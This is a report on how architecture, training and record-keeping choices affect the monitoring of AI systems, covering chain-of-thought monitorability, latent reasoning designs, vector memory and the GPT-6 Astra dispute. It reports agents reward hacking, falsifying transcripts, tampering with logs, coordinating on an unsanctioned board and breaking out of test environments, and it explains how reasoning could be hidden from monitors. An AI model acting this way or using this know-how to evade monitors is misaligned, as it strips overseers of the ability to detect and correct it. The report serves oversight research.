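# Early AI Design and Training Decisions That Limit Later Oversight

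## What overseers can observe in an AI system, and what it takes to restore lost access

Overseeing an AI system means finding out what it is doing and catching it when it does something unwanted. Developers' safety staff, outside evaluators, government institutes and, after an accident, investigators all do this work. They depend on what they can inspect, and developers settle much of that early, often for reasons unrelated to oversight. For example, staff can read the reasoning of a model built to reason in written text, but if a model is built to reason in internal lists of numbers, no later policy will produce a text to read. Training rewards, the design of a system's tools and the choice to keep or delete logs also affect what overseers can inspect.

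A monitor is a person, program or second AI model that reads a system's reasoning, actions or internal states to detect unwanted behaviour. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended, based on its actions, outputs and other evidence.

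AI systems generate extensive logs, written reasoning and internal data, which, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), make their work easier to audit than the same work done by people. But this advantage depends on how developers currently build these systems, and different design choices could reduce it.

### Why hard problems end up in writing

Nearly all leading AI systems use an architecture called the transformer, which produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model turns each token of the text so far into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and another operation transforms the result. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software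 then picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again to produce the next.

Information inside this stack moves only upward. When a layer processes a token, it can draw on the vectors of earlier tokens only from lower layers. A result that emerges at the top can return to the bottom only if the model writes it as a token, which enters the first layer on the next pass.

This limits how much step-by-step work the model can do without writing anything. Suppose a model has 100 layers, and each layer can carry out one step of a calculation in which every step needs the result of the one before. A single pass then allows at most 100 steps. A longer prompt does not raise this limit, because it adds more vectors side by side but no more layers. If a model with L layers writes n tokens along the way, the limit rises to about (n + 1) × L steps, so a calculation of 1,000 steps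 needs at least nine written tokens in between. In practice it needs far more, because a token is a choice among perhaps 100,000 options and carries only about 17 bits. Real layers do not correspond neatly to steps of reasoning, but the number of layers still limits the length of the calculation. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the written text as the model's working memory, where it keeps intermediate results that it needs again.

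This text, which a reasoning model writes while working on a problem and before it answers or acts, is usually called the chain of thought (CoT). Developers encouraged it because it made models better, and overseers' ability to read it was a by-product. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes particularly large recent gains in mathematics, software engineering and science to letting models generate intermediate steps before they answer.

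### What there is to examine

The chain of thought is the richest source available. An action often looks the same whether its motive is innocent or not, and overseers can use the reasoning to tell the difference. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an OpenAI evaluation in which an agent's reasoning revealed a plan to cheat by skipping the tests of its code. The abstract of *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors reading the chain of thought outperform those that see only actions, and that leading models are "generally—but not perfectly—monitorable".

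Overseers can also observe an agent's actions. An agent is a model connected to tools such as a browser or a programming environment, and it acts by issuing tool calls, which are structured requests that other software carries out. Overseers can read these calls and their results without any access to the model's thinking, but this catches only harm that is recognizable from the calls and results themselves.

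Activations are the vectors a model computes as it runs. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier, to detect a particular concept in them, or they can alter the activations and watch what changes. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model took the harmful action in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but in more than 80% of them it said it suspected a test. When researchers suppressed the internal signals that seemed to carry this suspicion, it took the harmful action in up to 8 or 9% of cases under some settings. Altering the activations in random directions had no such effect. The altered model did no worse than its predecessor, so the finding was hardly alarming, but the behavioural test alone had found no harmful actions. Such an experiment requires the model's weights, the learned numbers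 that define it, which outsiders seldom have.

Many agents also keep notes between sessions and send messages to one another. These notes and messages are currently mostly text, so a monitor can read them the same way it reads a chain of thought.

Stored records preserve all of this for later. They include transcripts, tool logs, training data and checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training. Overseers can monitor a system live without these records, but anyone who starts a week later has nothing else to examine.

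### Monitoring, auditing and investigation

Overseers can monitor an AI system while it is in use. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, by miclchen, summarises OpenAI's March 2026 account of how it monitors its internal coding agents. A second model reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end, reading the full chain of thought, messages, tool calls and tool outputs, and passes only problematic cases to people. This monitoring covers more than 99.9% of internal coding traffic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) that companies and governments also run monitors during training and testing. In March 2026 the US standards agency NIST (2026) described best practices, validated methods and even common terminology for monitoring deployed systems as nascent.

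Auditors who examine a system before release try to establish what it would do in situations it has not yet met. They need to run the model many times and, ideally, to look inside it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) treats auditability as a matter of designing the system, and the organisation around it, so that the necessary data and decisions are available and traceable. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be, a problem that monitoring partly avoids.

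Investigation begins after an incident, and its needs are the easiest to overlook in advance. In July 2026, agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts and the message board the agents had used to coordinate. According to Henry's account of their findings, agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated, all on a small scale. The investigators could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI describes as an internal research prototype.

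The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR says a proper investigation requires: the ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour, complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff, and automated searches of the training data for similar episodes. All of these except the interviews depend on material that the developer must have saved beforehand.

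### The order in which developers decide

Developers first choose the architecture, which determines whether long reasoning has to pass through text. Next is pretraining, a long and expensive stage in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Pretraining teaches the model ordinary language and determines how much it can work out without writing. Post-training follows, and today it is largely reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. If the score depends on how the reasoning looks, the model learns to produce reasoning that looks right. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links each of these stages to changes in how far overseers can rely on the model's written reasoning.

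Next, the developer gives the model tools, a system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation) and scaffolding (the code that passes inputs and outputs between the model and its tools). These choices determine which actions leave a visible trace.

Record-keeping usually gets attention last, although it concerns every earlier stage. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and the cause was not obvious to the company. OpenAI wrote that several training changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. Ezell and colleagues use the case to argue that investigators need system documentation, access to the system, logs of what the agent did, and information about its tools. Without a record of what changed and when, nobody can separate the effect of one change from another.

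### Four levels of reversal cost

Some of these choices are easy to undo and others are not. The four levels below classify them by what a developer must redo to restore a lost form of oversight. This classification is the report's own, not an established standard. The example is an imaginary coding agent that has deleted a customer's database. The company wants to know why the agent did it and to catch the next attempt.

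| Level | What the developer must do | The deleted database |
|---|---|---|
| Settings change | Switch on or reconnect something that already exists | The agent writes readable reasoning, but nobody had turned on the monitor. Staff turn it on. |
| Repeated post-training | Retrain the model, keeping the result of pretraining | Training had rewarded reasoning that pleased a monitor, so the text hides the plan. The developer goes back to a checkpoint from before that stage and trains again without the reward. |
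| Repeated pretraining | Build a new model from the beginning | The agent plans in internal vectors and writes no reasoning. The developer must train a model with a different architecture. |
| Impossible | Nothing will help | The company has deleted the transcript and tool logs. Nobody can establish what the agent had read before it acted. |

The levels rank losses of access by how much work they take to repair, and a loss that is easy to repair can still do great damage. OpenAI's monitor for reasoning text was not running during the Hugging Face incident. In a passage that Henry quotes, the company stated that the monitor would have alerted the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems" if it had been running. Switching on a monitor is a settings change, but it lets overseers see only what happens from then on. They can study earlier events only if someone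 kept the records.

Saved checkpoints make lost access easier to restore. A developer who has discarded every checkpoint from before a damaging stage may have to pretrain again to undo a post-training mistake. It is less clear whether access to the prototype from the July incident can be restored. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, according to a company statement quoted under *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a repost of METR's report on the forum LessWrong. If the weights still exist, the company could reopen them to investigators, but destroying them would permanently eliminate that evidence.

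It is still uncertain how well post-training can repair damage from earlier post-training. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) took three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, each for a different reason, and added a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. Monitorability improved in all three. This suggests that the second level is possible in practice, but improvement in test models doesn't prove that a developer could fully restore a large commercial one.

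### The 2025 warning about development decisions

Korbak and 40 co-authors brought these concerns together in a July 2025 position paper, which reports no new experiment. They worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, UK AISI and several research groups, so employees of direct competitors signed the same warning. The paper's central distinction is between the reasons a model produces readable reasoning at all.

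Monitoring a model's written reasoning can work for two reasons. The first is necessity. On a hard enough task, a transformer has to use the text as working memory, as explained above, and people can by default understand what it writes because it learned human language in pretraining. The second is propensity. Models often reason aloud on tasks they could have done silently. Monitors have caught models writing such things as "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, but Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of this success depends on necessity and how much on propensity.

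This difference affects how hard it is to restore lost access. Modest further training can remove a model's habit of writing out its reasoning, and more training might restore it. The need to write disappears when a model becomes able to do the dangerous task without writing, either because it is more capable or because its architecture allows latent reasoning, meaning multi-step reasoning carried out in internal vectors. Losing that need is much harder to reverse than losing the habit.

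Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning, overseers may miss signs of harm. The model could write harmless-looking steps and keep the incriminating ones in its activations, or give words private meanings. Some dangerous acts may also need little reasoning. The paper says that the gravest risks, such as a model secretly copying its own weights out of a company, probably require extended planning, but it calls the question open.

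The paper names several developments that could deprive overseers of readable reasoning, including reinforcement learning on a much larger scale, rewards applied directly to the reasoning, indirect pressure from rewards on the final answer, and new architectures. It therefore asks developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train and release. For instance, a developer might reconsider an architecture without readable reasoning, or return to an earlier checkpoint if monitorability drops during training. The paper doesn't ask developers to preserve monitorability in every case, because supervising the reasoning directly might improve models' behavior enough to justify some loss of visibility.

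### The UK study of how oversight could erode

In May 2026, UK AISI's *Loss of Oversight* extended the question beyond the chain of thought. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-governmental organisations and universities, reviewed the literature and did their own analysis. They identified more than twenty distinct ways oversight could degrade.

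Their main finding is that present-day oversight relies on properties that current systems have but later ones may not. Current models reason, store memories and exchange messages in text. Their ability to game evaluations is limited, and people can make some sense of their internal representations. UK AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, says that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems, but that developers do not routinely track many of these properties, so some could be lost without anyone noticing.

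The fallback methods differ in how useful and developed they are. The study treats monitoring actions alone as a minimum safeguard, which helps when a harmful act is plainly incriminating but is not enough by itself. Simple probes on activations are starting to be used commercially, but more ambitious methods of reading a model's internals are not mature enough to support a safety argument. Training models to be honest about their own conduct is at an early stage, and that honesty may not carry over from training to real use.

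These are structured expert judgements, not measurements. A "likely" rating means a 55 to 75% chance that the problem reaches the stated severity before AI research and development is fully automated. The experts disagreed on points that would change the conclusion, including whether latent reasoning will displace written reasoning and whether monitoring and blocking actions could prevent enough harm without written reasoning. If it could, losing the chain of thought would matter much less. The count of twenty pathways also doesn't show how likely a general failure is, because several could share a cause and occur together. Jordan Taylor, the lead author, rates current oversight as "Not great, not terrible" and lists which monitoring methods would fail at the same time among the questions most worth researching.

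The study recommends that developers preserve oversight by keeping the most informative and fragile sources out of training, so that these remain an independent check, designing systems to reason and store memory in text where possible, and storing logs good enough to reproduce worrying behaviour. The institute has since tracked the relevant properties in its own tests of new models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than anticipated.

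## Architectures that reason without writing the steps down

Several newer designs let a transformer feed results from its top layers back to its bottom layers without writing them as tokens. Some of these designs produce no readable reasoning, while others still produce text but no longer require the model to put everything it is working on into words.

Developers train a model by computing gradients, which show how a small change to each number in the calculation would reduce the model's error. Gradients can pass through a vector but not through a written token, because picking one token from a list is all or nothing and allows no small changes. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes vectors especially likely to become unreadable, because training adjusts them to be useful to the next layer whether or not they have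 a meaning people would recognise. Reinforcement learning also rewards useful reasoning, but it mostly searches among texts that a model of human language would already produce.

### Continuous chain of thought

Coconut, a method published in December 2024, replaces the written steps with vectors that the model feeds back into itself. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) writes this loop as e(t+1) = g(h(t)), where h(t) is the last layer's output after step t and e(t+1) is the first layer's input at the next step. The function g either makes a small learned adjustment to the vector or leaves it unchanged.

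Training starts from a model that writes out its reasoning steps. At each stage the developer replaces one more written step with a vector, until no written steps remain, and gradients flow through the vectors. When the finished model answers a question, it produces a fixed number of vectors and then switches back to text, so a reader sees only the question and the answer.

The gains from these architectures have been modest. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, retrained Coconut on Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion learned weights. On grade-school arithmetic, Coconut scored 35.7%, against 59.4% for the same base model with written reasoning and 30.1% with no reasoning. CODI, a 2025 method that trains the latent model to match the internal states of a model that writes out its reasoning, scored 56.0% and used less than half as many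 tokens as written reasoning.

On a logic test, Coconut's latent reasoning beat both answering immediately and writing the steps down. Earlier researchers had taken such results as a sign that Coconut explores many paths at once. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that the models almost always gave the same answers on logic problems when all the latent steps were removed. When they trained single models that could answer in any of the three modes, latent reasoning lost almost all of its advantage over answering immediately. That advantage had come from the training, so these logic scores are poor evidence that latent reasoning works better than writing the steps down.

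### Recurrent depth

A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same layers several times before it produces a token. Researchers call this recurrent depth, and the idea goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2018. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the engineering of language models, explains it with Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model from July 2026. The vectors pass through all 22 of its layers twice, so the calculation is as long as in a 44-layer model and takes about as much compute to run, but only 22 layers' worth of weights are stored. During training, gradients flow back through both passes.

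A looped model can still write an ordinary chain of thought. As Raschka points out, reusing layers adds computation between one token and the next, just as adding layers does. The model carries no hidden state between tokens beyond what attention already provides. But it does more computation per token that overseers can't read, so it may need to write less.

Huginn, a 2025 research model with 3.5 billion parameters, took looping much further. It has two opening layers, four shared layers that it repeats, and two closing layers. Its developers varied the number of loops at random during training, so whoever runs the model can choose 8, 32 or 64. At 64 loops, each token passes through the equivalent of 260 layers. Performance on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, mostly levelled off after about eight loops, but more loops further improved arithmetic and programming.

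Raschka also describes a 2025 experiment in which looping improved a model's multi-step mathematics but barely changed how much information it could memorise. Loops therefore seem to help most with work that a standard model would have to write down.

The best evidence on how looping affects training compute comes from SMELT, a September 2026 study that Raschka summarises. SMELT ran the middle half of the layers twice and shrank the model elsewhere to keep the computation per token equal. From fitted curves, it estimated that looping needs 6.8 to 18% less training compute to reach the same prediction error. That saving is useful for a company training a large model, though the estimate covers only two passes through the looped layers.

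### Full-bandwidth transformers

*Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that carries hidden work from one token to the next, whereas looping keeps it within a single token. A standard model discards the vector from its top layer once it has picked a token. This model combines that vector with the chosen token and feeds both into the bottom layer at the next step. It still writes ordinary text, but the vector can carry far more information between steps than the text can.

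Standard training processes all the tokens of a text at once, whereas this feedback requires each token to wait for the one before. Wang and colleagues get around this by processing the whole text several times. After an ordinary first pass, the second pass shifts the resulting vectors one place to the right and combines them with the tokens. They found that three passes were enough for the vectors to settle. In the main runs, they used a single pass for the first 75% of training and added the extra passes only after that. Gradients flow from later passes back into the vectors of earlier ones.

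After instruction tuning, a billion-parameter model with feedback, trained on 400 billion tokens, scored 73.1% on the arithmetic test GSM8K. Standard models of the same size scored 68.4% when trained on the same number of tokens and 70.1% when trained on a trillion. The extra passes raised the feedback model's training compute by half, but feedback adds less than 1% to the compute per token when the model generates text.

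Before instruction tuning, the models often wrote less when feedback was on, as expected if the vectors were holding intermediate results. The effect weakened after tuning, and Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the tuning examples came from models that write out every step. They suggest that further training with feedback on might keep the written reasoning short, but they have not tested this. If they are right, the written reasoning in the current models is partly copied from other models, and ordinary reinforcement learning could gradually remove it.

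Other researchers are refining the idea. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) describes a training method that needs less compute because it randomly uses one or two passes per update. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) widens the channel further by letting layers draw on the outputs of many deeper layers at the previous token, instead of only the top one.

### Invented reasoning tokens

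A model can also reason in tokens that mean nothing to people. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) added 64 new tokens to existing models and trained them to reason in sequences of these tokens, up to 128 long. In their example, a standard model solves a travel problem in eight lines of algebra. The retrained model outputs a string of labels beginning C, AE, F, A and then gives the same answer, 120 km.

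The new tokens start with random vectors, so the model first has to learn a use for them. In the first phase, each training example contains the question, a written solution, a string of new tokens and the answer. The researchers prevent the model from using the written solution directly when it produces the answer, so any useful information from the solution has to pass through the new tokens. In the second phase, they remove the written solution and train the model on strings it generates itself. They repeat the two phases three times and finish with reinforcement learning that rewards strings leading to good answers. No gradients pass through the choice of token, but the tokens had no human meaning from the start.

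With Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, the method scored 90.8% on the mathematics test MATH-500 using an average of 144 tokens per problem. The same model with written reasoning and similar training scored 92.6% using 1,671 tokens. On the harder GPQA-Diamond science questions, the method scored 50.5%, compared with 51.5% for written reasoning, and the new tokens cut the length by a factor of almost eight.

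This large saving came with a small loss and required no new pretraining. A monitor can log every token but has no list of what the tokens mean. Shuffling the tokens lowered the MATH-500 score by almost eight points, so their order carries information. Ramji and colleagues suggest that researchers could analyse the tokens for monitoring, but have not yet translated them.

### DiffusionGemma: a readability test

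Text diffusion drops the left-to-right order. Google's DiffusionGemma, released in June 2026, starts with a canvas of 256 random tokens and revises all of them together. At each step it keeps the tokens it predicts with high confidence and replaces the others with new random ones. It usually finishes a canvas in 12 to 16 steps, while a standard model would need 256 passes to write the same amount. For longer answers, it adds the finished canvas to the prompt and starts a new one.

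Each step passes the tokens on the canvas and a vector for each position to the next step. The vector blends the representations of all possible tokens, weighted by how likely the model considers each. It could therefore hold several alternatives that never appear in the text. The blend can also carry gradients, which a single chosen token cannot.

In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) tested whether these vectors hide reasoning. They reduced each vector to the tokens with a probability above 3%, and performance on programming, mathematics and science benchmarks did not fall. Performance evidently did not depend on whatever else the vectors contained, at least on average.

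They then examined the surviving tokens across 800 user prompts. Even in the first steps, more than 85% matched or resembled a token that ended up at the same position or close by, so they were mostly early guesses at the final text. The definition of resemblance was loose, as any of a token's 50 nearest neighbours counted, but the result makes a large hidden argument unlikely in these cases. If the guesses are considered readable, the model's longest unreadable stretch of computation is close in length to that of its standard counterpart, Gemma 4.

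Finally, they compared how well monitors could infer what the two models were doing from their written output. Monitors did about equally well on both, even though DiffusionGemma wrote less. The test has two important limitations. Most answers ran over several canvases, and between canvases DiffusionGemma works from left to right like other language models. It also never misbehaved on the one openly available dataset designed to catch misconduct, so the comparison does not measure how visible its misconduct would be.

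Some of their case studies are less reassuring. They asked the model to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, but to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In some runs, the model first wrote the 3, used it to work out later terms, and then replaced it with "Gold". The finished text therefore omits a digit that the calculation depended on. A monitor with access to the intermediate steps could catch this, but it would have much more to process and cost more to run.

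DiffusionGemma shows that an unusual architecture can stay readable. Engels and colleagues attribute this largely to specific design choices, such as building the vectors out of ordinary token representations. They warn that larger canvases or heavy reinforcement learning could change the result, and they want developers to repeat the audit on each new latent-reasoning model.

### Attempts to decode latent reasoning

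If researchers could translate the vectors into words, losing the text would matter less. The simplest method treats a vector as if the model were about to write a token, and lists the most likely tokens. Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied this to Coconut and CODI models built on GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B. In one problem, Carmen solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The vectors yielded 30, then 40, then 70, the results a person would write down at each step.

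When the models answered correctly, the method found a known correct solution in the vectors for 65 to 93% of problems, depending on the model. It found solutions borrowed from unrelated problems at most 8% of the time, so it was not finding patterns in noise. The success rates do depend on numbers in the question. When the search had to find every number in the vectors, the rates fell to between 8 and 17% for three of the four models.

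An overseer rarely has the correct solution to search for. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore built a second method that proposes steps and tests each one by changing a number in the question and checking whether the vector changes to match. For Coconut on GPT-2 Small, it recovered a solution for 93% of correct answers under the loosest standard of proof and 67% under the strictest. The recovery rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers, and it fell by up to 49 points when Coconut was moved from GPT-2 Small to the larger Llama model.

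Both weaknesses affect the cases where oversight most needs help, because monitors look for reasoning that has gone wrong and the models that worry developers are thousands of times larger than GPT-2 Small. These small models had also learned their latent steps from written solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe caution that the method may fail on a model that learned latent reasoning during pretraining, without written solutions to imitate.

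*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) extends the work to models of up to eight billion parameters and reports that researchers can steer the reasoning by altering the vectors. This is stronger evidence that the vectors affect the answer, but steering a calculation is easier than fully explaining it.

A decoder can also add false details. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) describes a model trained to reason in compressed tokens and a separate decoder trained to expand them into sentences. The decoder usually recovered the right arithmetic but sometimes wrote "Ethan" for "Eliza" or "miles" for "meters". The paper treats these errors as trivial, which is fair for a maths exercise, but an investigator asking which customer's database an agent meant to delete would need such details to be right.

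### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

These designs were a research matter until 1 September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* made the architecture of GPT-6 Astra a public issue. OpenAI released the model two days later. According to Fortune (2026), The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth. Fortune added that part of the model's reasoning would therefore not appear in natural language.

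Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, had just led its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. In a post quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks’*, Greenblatt wrote that this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Greenblatt added that the lack of written reasoning would have greatly undermined the investigation.

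Within hours, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the reporting was "confused". He said the depth of computation in OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". By depth he meant the length of the chain of operations in the model, so by his account Astra can do at most twice as much sequential work as GPT-4 before each token.

Several critics softened their view. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the report very bad if true, later said the change appeared to be only a minor increase in hidden reasoning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was not too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but saw a serious risk of a slide towards many loops.

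OpenAI's statements settle less than the exchange might suggest:

| Claim about Astra | Status |
|---|---|
| Its computation is at most about twice as deep as GPT-4's | Stated by Pachocki |
| Its written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessors' | Stated in OpenAI's system card, the safety document published with the model |
| Architecture did not cause that decline | Stated as a belief by OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak |
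| It uses recurrent depth | Reported by The Information; Pachocki neither confirmed nor denied it |
| OpenAI limited the looping to keep the reasoning readable | Attributed to OpenAI researchers by Fortune |
| How many loops it uses, and whether it was trained to use more | Not public |

If Fortune's account is exact, it amounts to an acknowledgement that Astra loops. Pachocki's own statement does not mention loops. Raschka thinks looping is highly likely, but notes that the statement would equally fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers. Outsiders cannot check the factor of two either, because OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's architecture.

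If the statement is accurate, the alarm about Astra itself was overdone. Running 50 layers twice doesn't allow a longer calculation than running 100 layers once, and nobody had treated a 100-layer model as a crisis. The episode also showed how little information outsiders had. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 position paper asking developers to evaluate and report monitorability. Yet the public learned about the architecture from a leak and a few social media posts.

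### Would a few loops lead to many?

Much of the remaining worry is about later increases in looping. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued that once OpenAI has a looped model, it could greatly increase the looping. An ordinary model's depth is fixed when pretraining begins, so doubling it means training another model. In a looped model, depth is partly an adjustable setting. Huginn is the strongest example, since anyone running it can go from 8 loops to 64 without retraining it. Competitive pressure could then lead developers to add loops a few at a time, with no single increase large enough to cause an outcry.

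Huginn can do this because its developers trained it with varying numbers of loops. Nanbeige's developers fixed the number at two. They found that a third pass improved the model only slightly and made training slower and less stable. Each extra loop also takes as much computation as another set of layers and needs its own memory for earlier tokens. Ouro, a looped model from ByteDance, runs its layers four times. The savings in SMELT came from two passes, and no public experiment shows that dozens of loops are worthwhile in a model of Astra's size.

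A small amount of looping therefore makes more looping easier, because the company gains the software and the experience, but on current evidence the company has little reason to go very far. The argument that a little looping leads to much more would be much stronger if OpenAI had trained Astra on many loops and only restricted the number in use. An auditor with access to the training configuration could check this in an afternoon.

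Developers can also get extensive hidden reasoning more directly, without ever building a looped model. Wang and colleagues start with an ordinary, partly trained model and add feedback late in pretraining, and a company could do the same. A limit on the number of loops would not prevent this, so any commitment would have to cover every channel that carries unread information from one step to the next.

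### What it would cost to go back

The cost of restoring readable reasoning depends on the design and on what the developer kept.

| Design | Easiest way back | Reversal cost |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut, CODI and invented tokens | Return to the checkpoint from before the latent training | Repeated post-training |
| Looped model with a variable number of loops | Run fewer loops | Settings change |
| Looped model with a fixed number of loops | Train a shallower model | Repeated pretraining |
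| Full-bandwidth transformer | Turn off the feedback | Settings change, in the models tested |
| Text diffusion | Pass only likely, readable tokens between steps | Settings change; repeated pretraining if performance collapses |

The entries where the hidden channel is easy to remove come from research models that had little chance to become dependent on it. With feedback off, the full-bandwidth model's GSM8K score fell from 73.1% to 68.1%, almost the same as that of a standard model trained on as many tokens. Wang and colleagues had included ordinary passes throughout its training, which preserved its ability to work without feedback. They did not test reinforcement learning. A model that spent months learning difficult tasks with feedback on might do far worse without it, and the developer would then have to repeat that training or give up the skills. A developer could reduce this risk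 by continuing to train and test the model with feedback off.

None of these repairs produces a written account of reasoning that has already happened, but the vectors may still be recoverable. Wang and colleagues reran four stored answers, averaging 420 tokens, through the model that had written them. Three passes reproduced its internal memory to within about 1.2%, and the reconstructed model predicted the same next token 99.9% of the time. An investigator with the complete text and the exact weights could therefore recompute much of the model's internal state at the time it acted. Interpreting that state would still require a decoder that works on a model of that size.

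## Memory and agent messages stored as vectors instead of text

The designs described so far hide reasoning inside one model while it works on one answer. Overseers also rely on the notes agents keep between sessions and the messages they exchange, which are still mostly text. Taylor and colleagues count memory among the five sources of oversight they examined, and UK AISI lists communication between agents as one of the four places where overseers can look. Developers could switch both from text to vectors, and could also store memory in the model's weights.

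### What overseers can do with text

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a forum post, describes how current AI products implement memory. Some search a collection of documents and paste the relevant passages into the prompt. Chat products summarise past conversations into a user profile and insert it at the start of each new conversation. Coding agents load a file of instructions, often named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, at the start of every session. In each case, the model's weights stay the same and it receives the memory as text. Document search often uses vectors to find the right passage, but the model still receives the passage itself.

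An overseer can read a memory stored as text, search it for a name, correct a line or compare today's version with last week's. Deleting a line and running the agent again gives a good indication of whether that line caused an action. Even in text, deleting a document may leave its contents repeated in a summary, but a search can usually find the copy.

Text messages were central to the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to METR, about 1,200 agents in separate test environments shared an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July 2026. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports more than 70,000 messages. The investigators found that the agents had developed a universal cheat for the benchmark within four hours. The agents then spent days working together to make the scorer accept their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. If the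 messages had been vectors, the investigators would have had only blocks of numbers and no direct way to follow the collaboration.

Text also has limits, since the messages on the board were readable and the break-in still happened. Agents can also drift away from ordinary language while still writing text. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) describes early results from GlossoGen, a platform for studying how communication develops in groups of agents.

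### Vector memory

A learned vector memory replaces the text file with a store of vectors. In a typical design, the model computes two vectors for each thing it keeps: a key k, which works like an address, and a value v, which holds the content. Later it computes a query q and compares it with every key. The memory returns a blend of the stored values:

m = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The weight wᵢ is large when q closely matches the key kᵢ. The model adds m to its own vectors. Developers can train the whole process with gradients, so the stored values can become as unreadable as the vectors in latent reasoning.

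The appeal of vector memory is mostly practical. A text memory takes up room in the prompt, and the model has to process it again in every session. A vector memory can compress a long history into a small space and keep details that a text summary would leave out.

Overseers lose most of their ability to inspect an agent's memory when it is stored as vectors instead of text. They can see when the agent added an entry, and they can delete it, but they cannot search the store for a customer's name. If an agent concludes that nobody reviews its changes at night, a monitor could flag that conclusion in a text memory, but with a vector memory the agent could retrieve it days later and act on it without leaving a readable trace of the plan in between. If many agents share the store, all of them can retrieve the conclusion. An agent that reads and writes the store without producing tokens could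 also continue one hidden chain of reasoning indefinitely.

Some vector memories are easier to inspect than others. In a design called Cartridges, the stored activations can correspond clearly to a particular text, so an overseer at least knows where the memory came from. A memory that an agent builds from months of its own experience has no such source text.

### Weights that change after release

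A system can also remember by changing its weights. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, distinguish three levels of continual learning, meaning learning that continues after release. At the first level, the system adapts within a session and forgets everything when the session ends. At the second, it writes to an external store that lasts across sessions. At the third, its weights change. The first two are already widely used, while the third is still mainly a research subject.

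The simplest version of the third level is ordinary training that never stops. After each session, the software computes how the weights θ should change to reduce some measure of error L, and takes a small step in that direction:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η∇L

Here ∇L is the gradient and η sets the size of the step. A more elaborate design, end-to-end test-time training, trains the model in advance to learn well from such steps. A commenter on the same forum post describes it as essentially "meta-learned fine-tuning".

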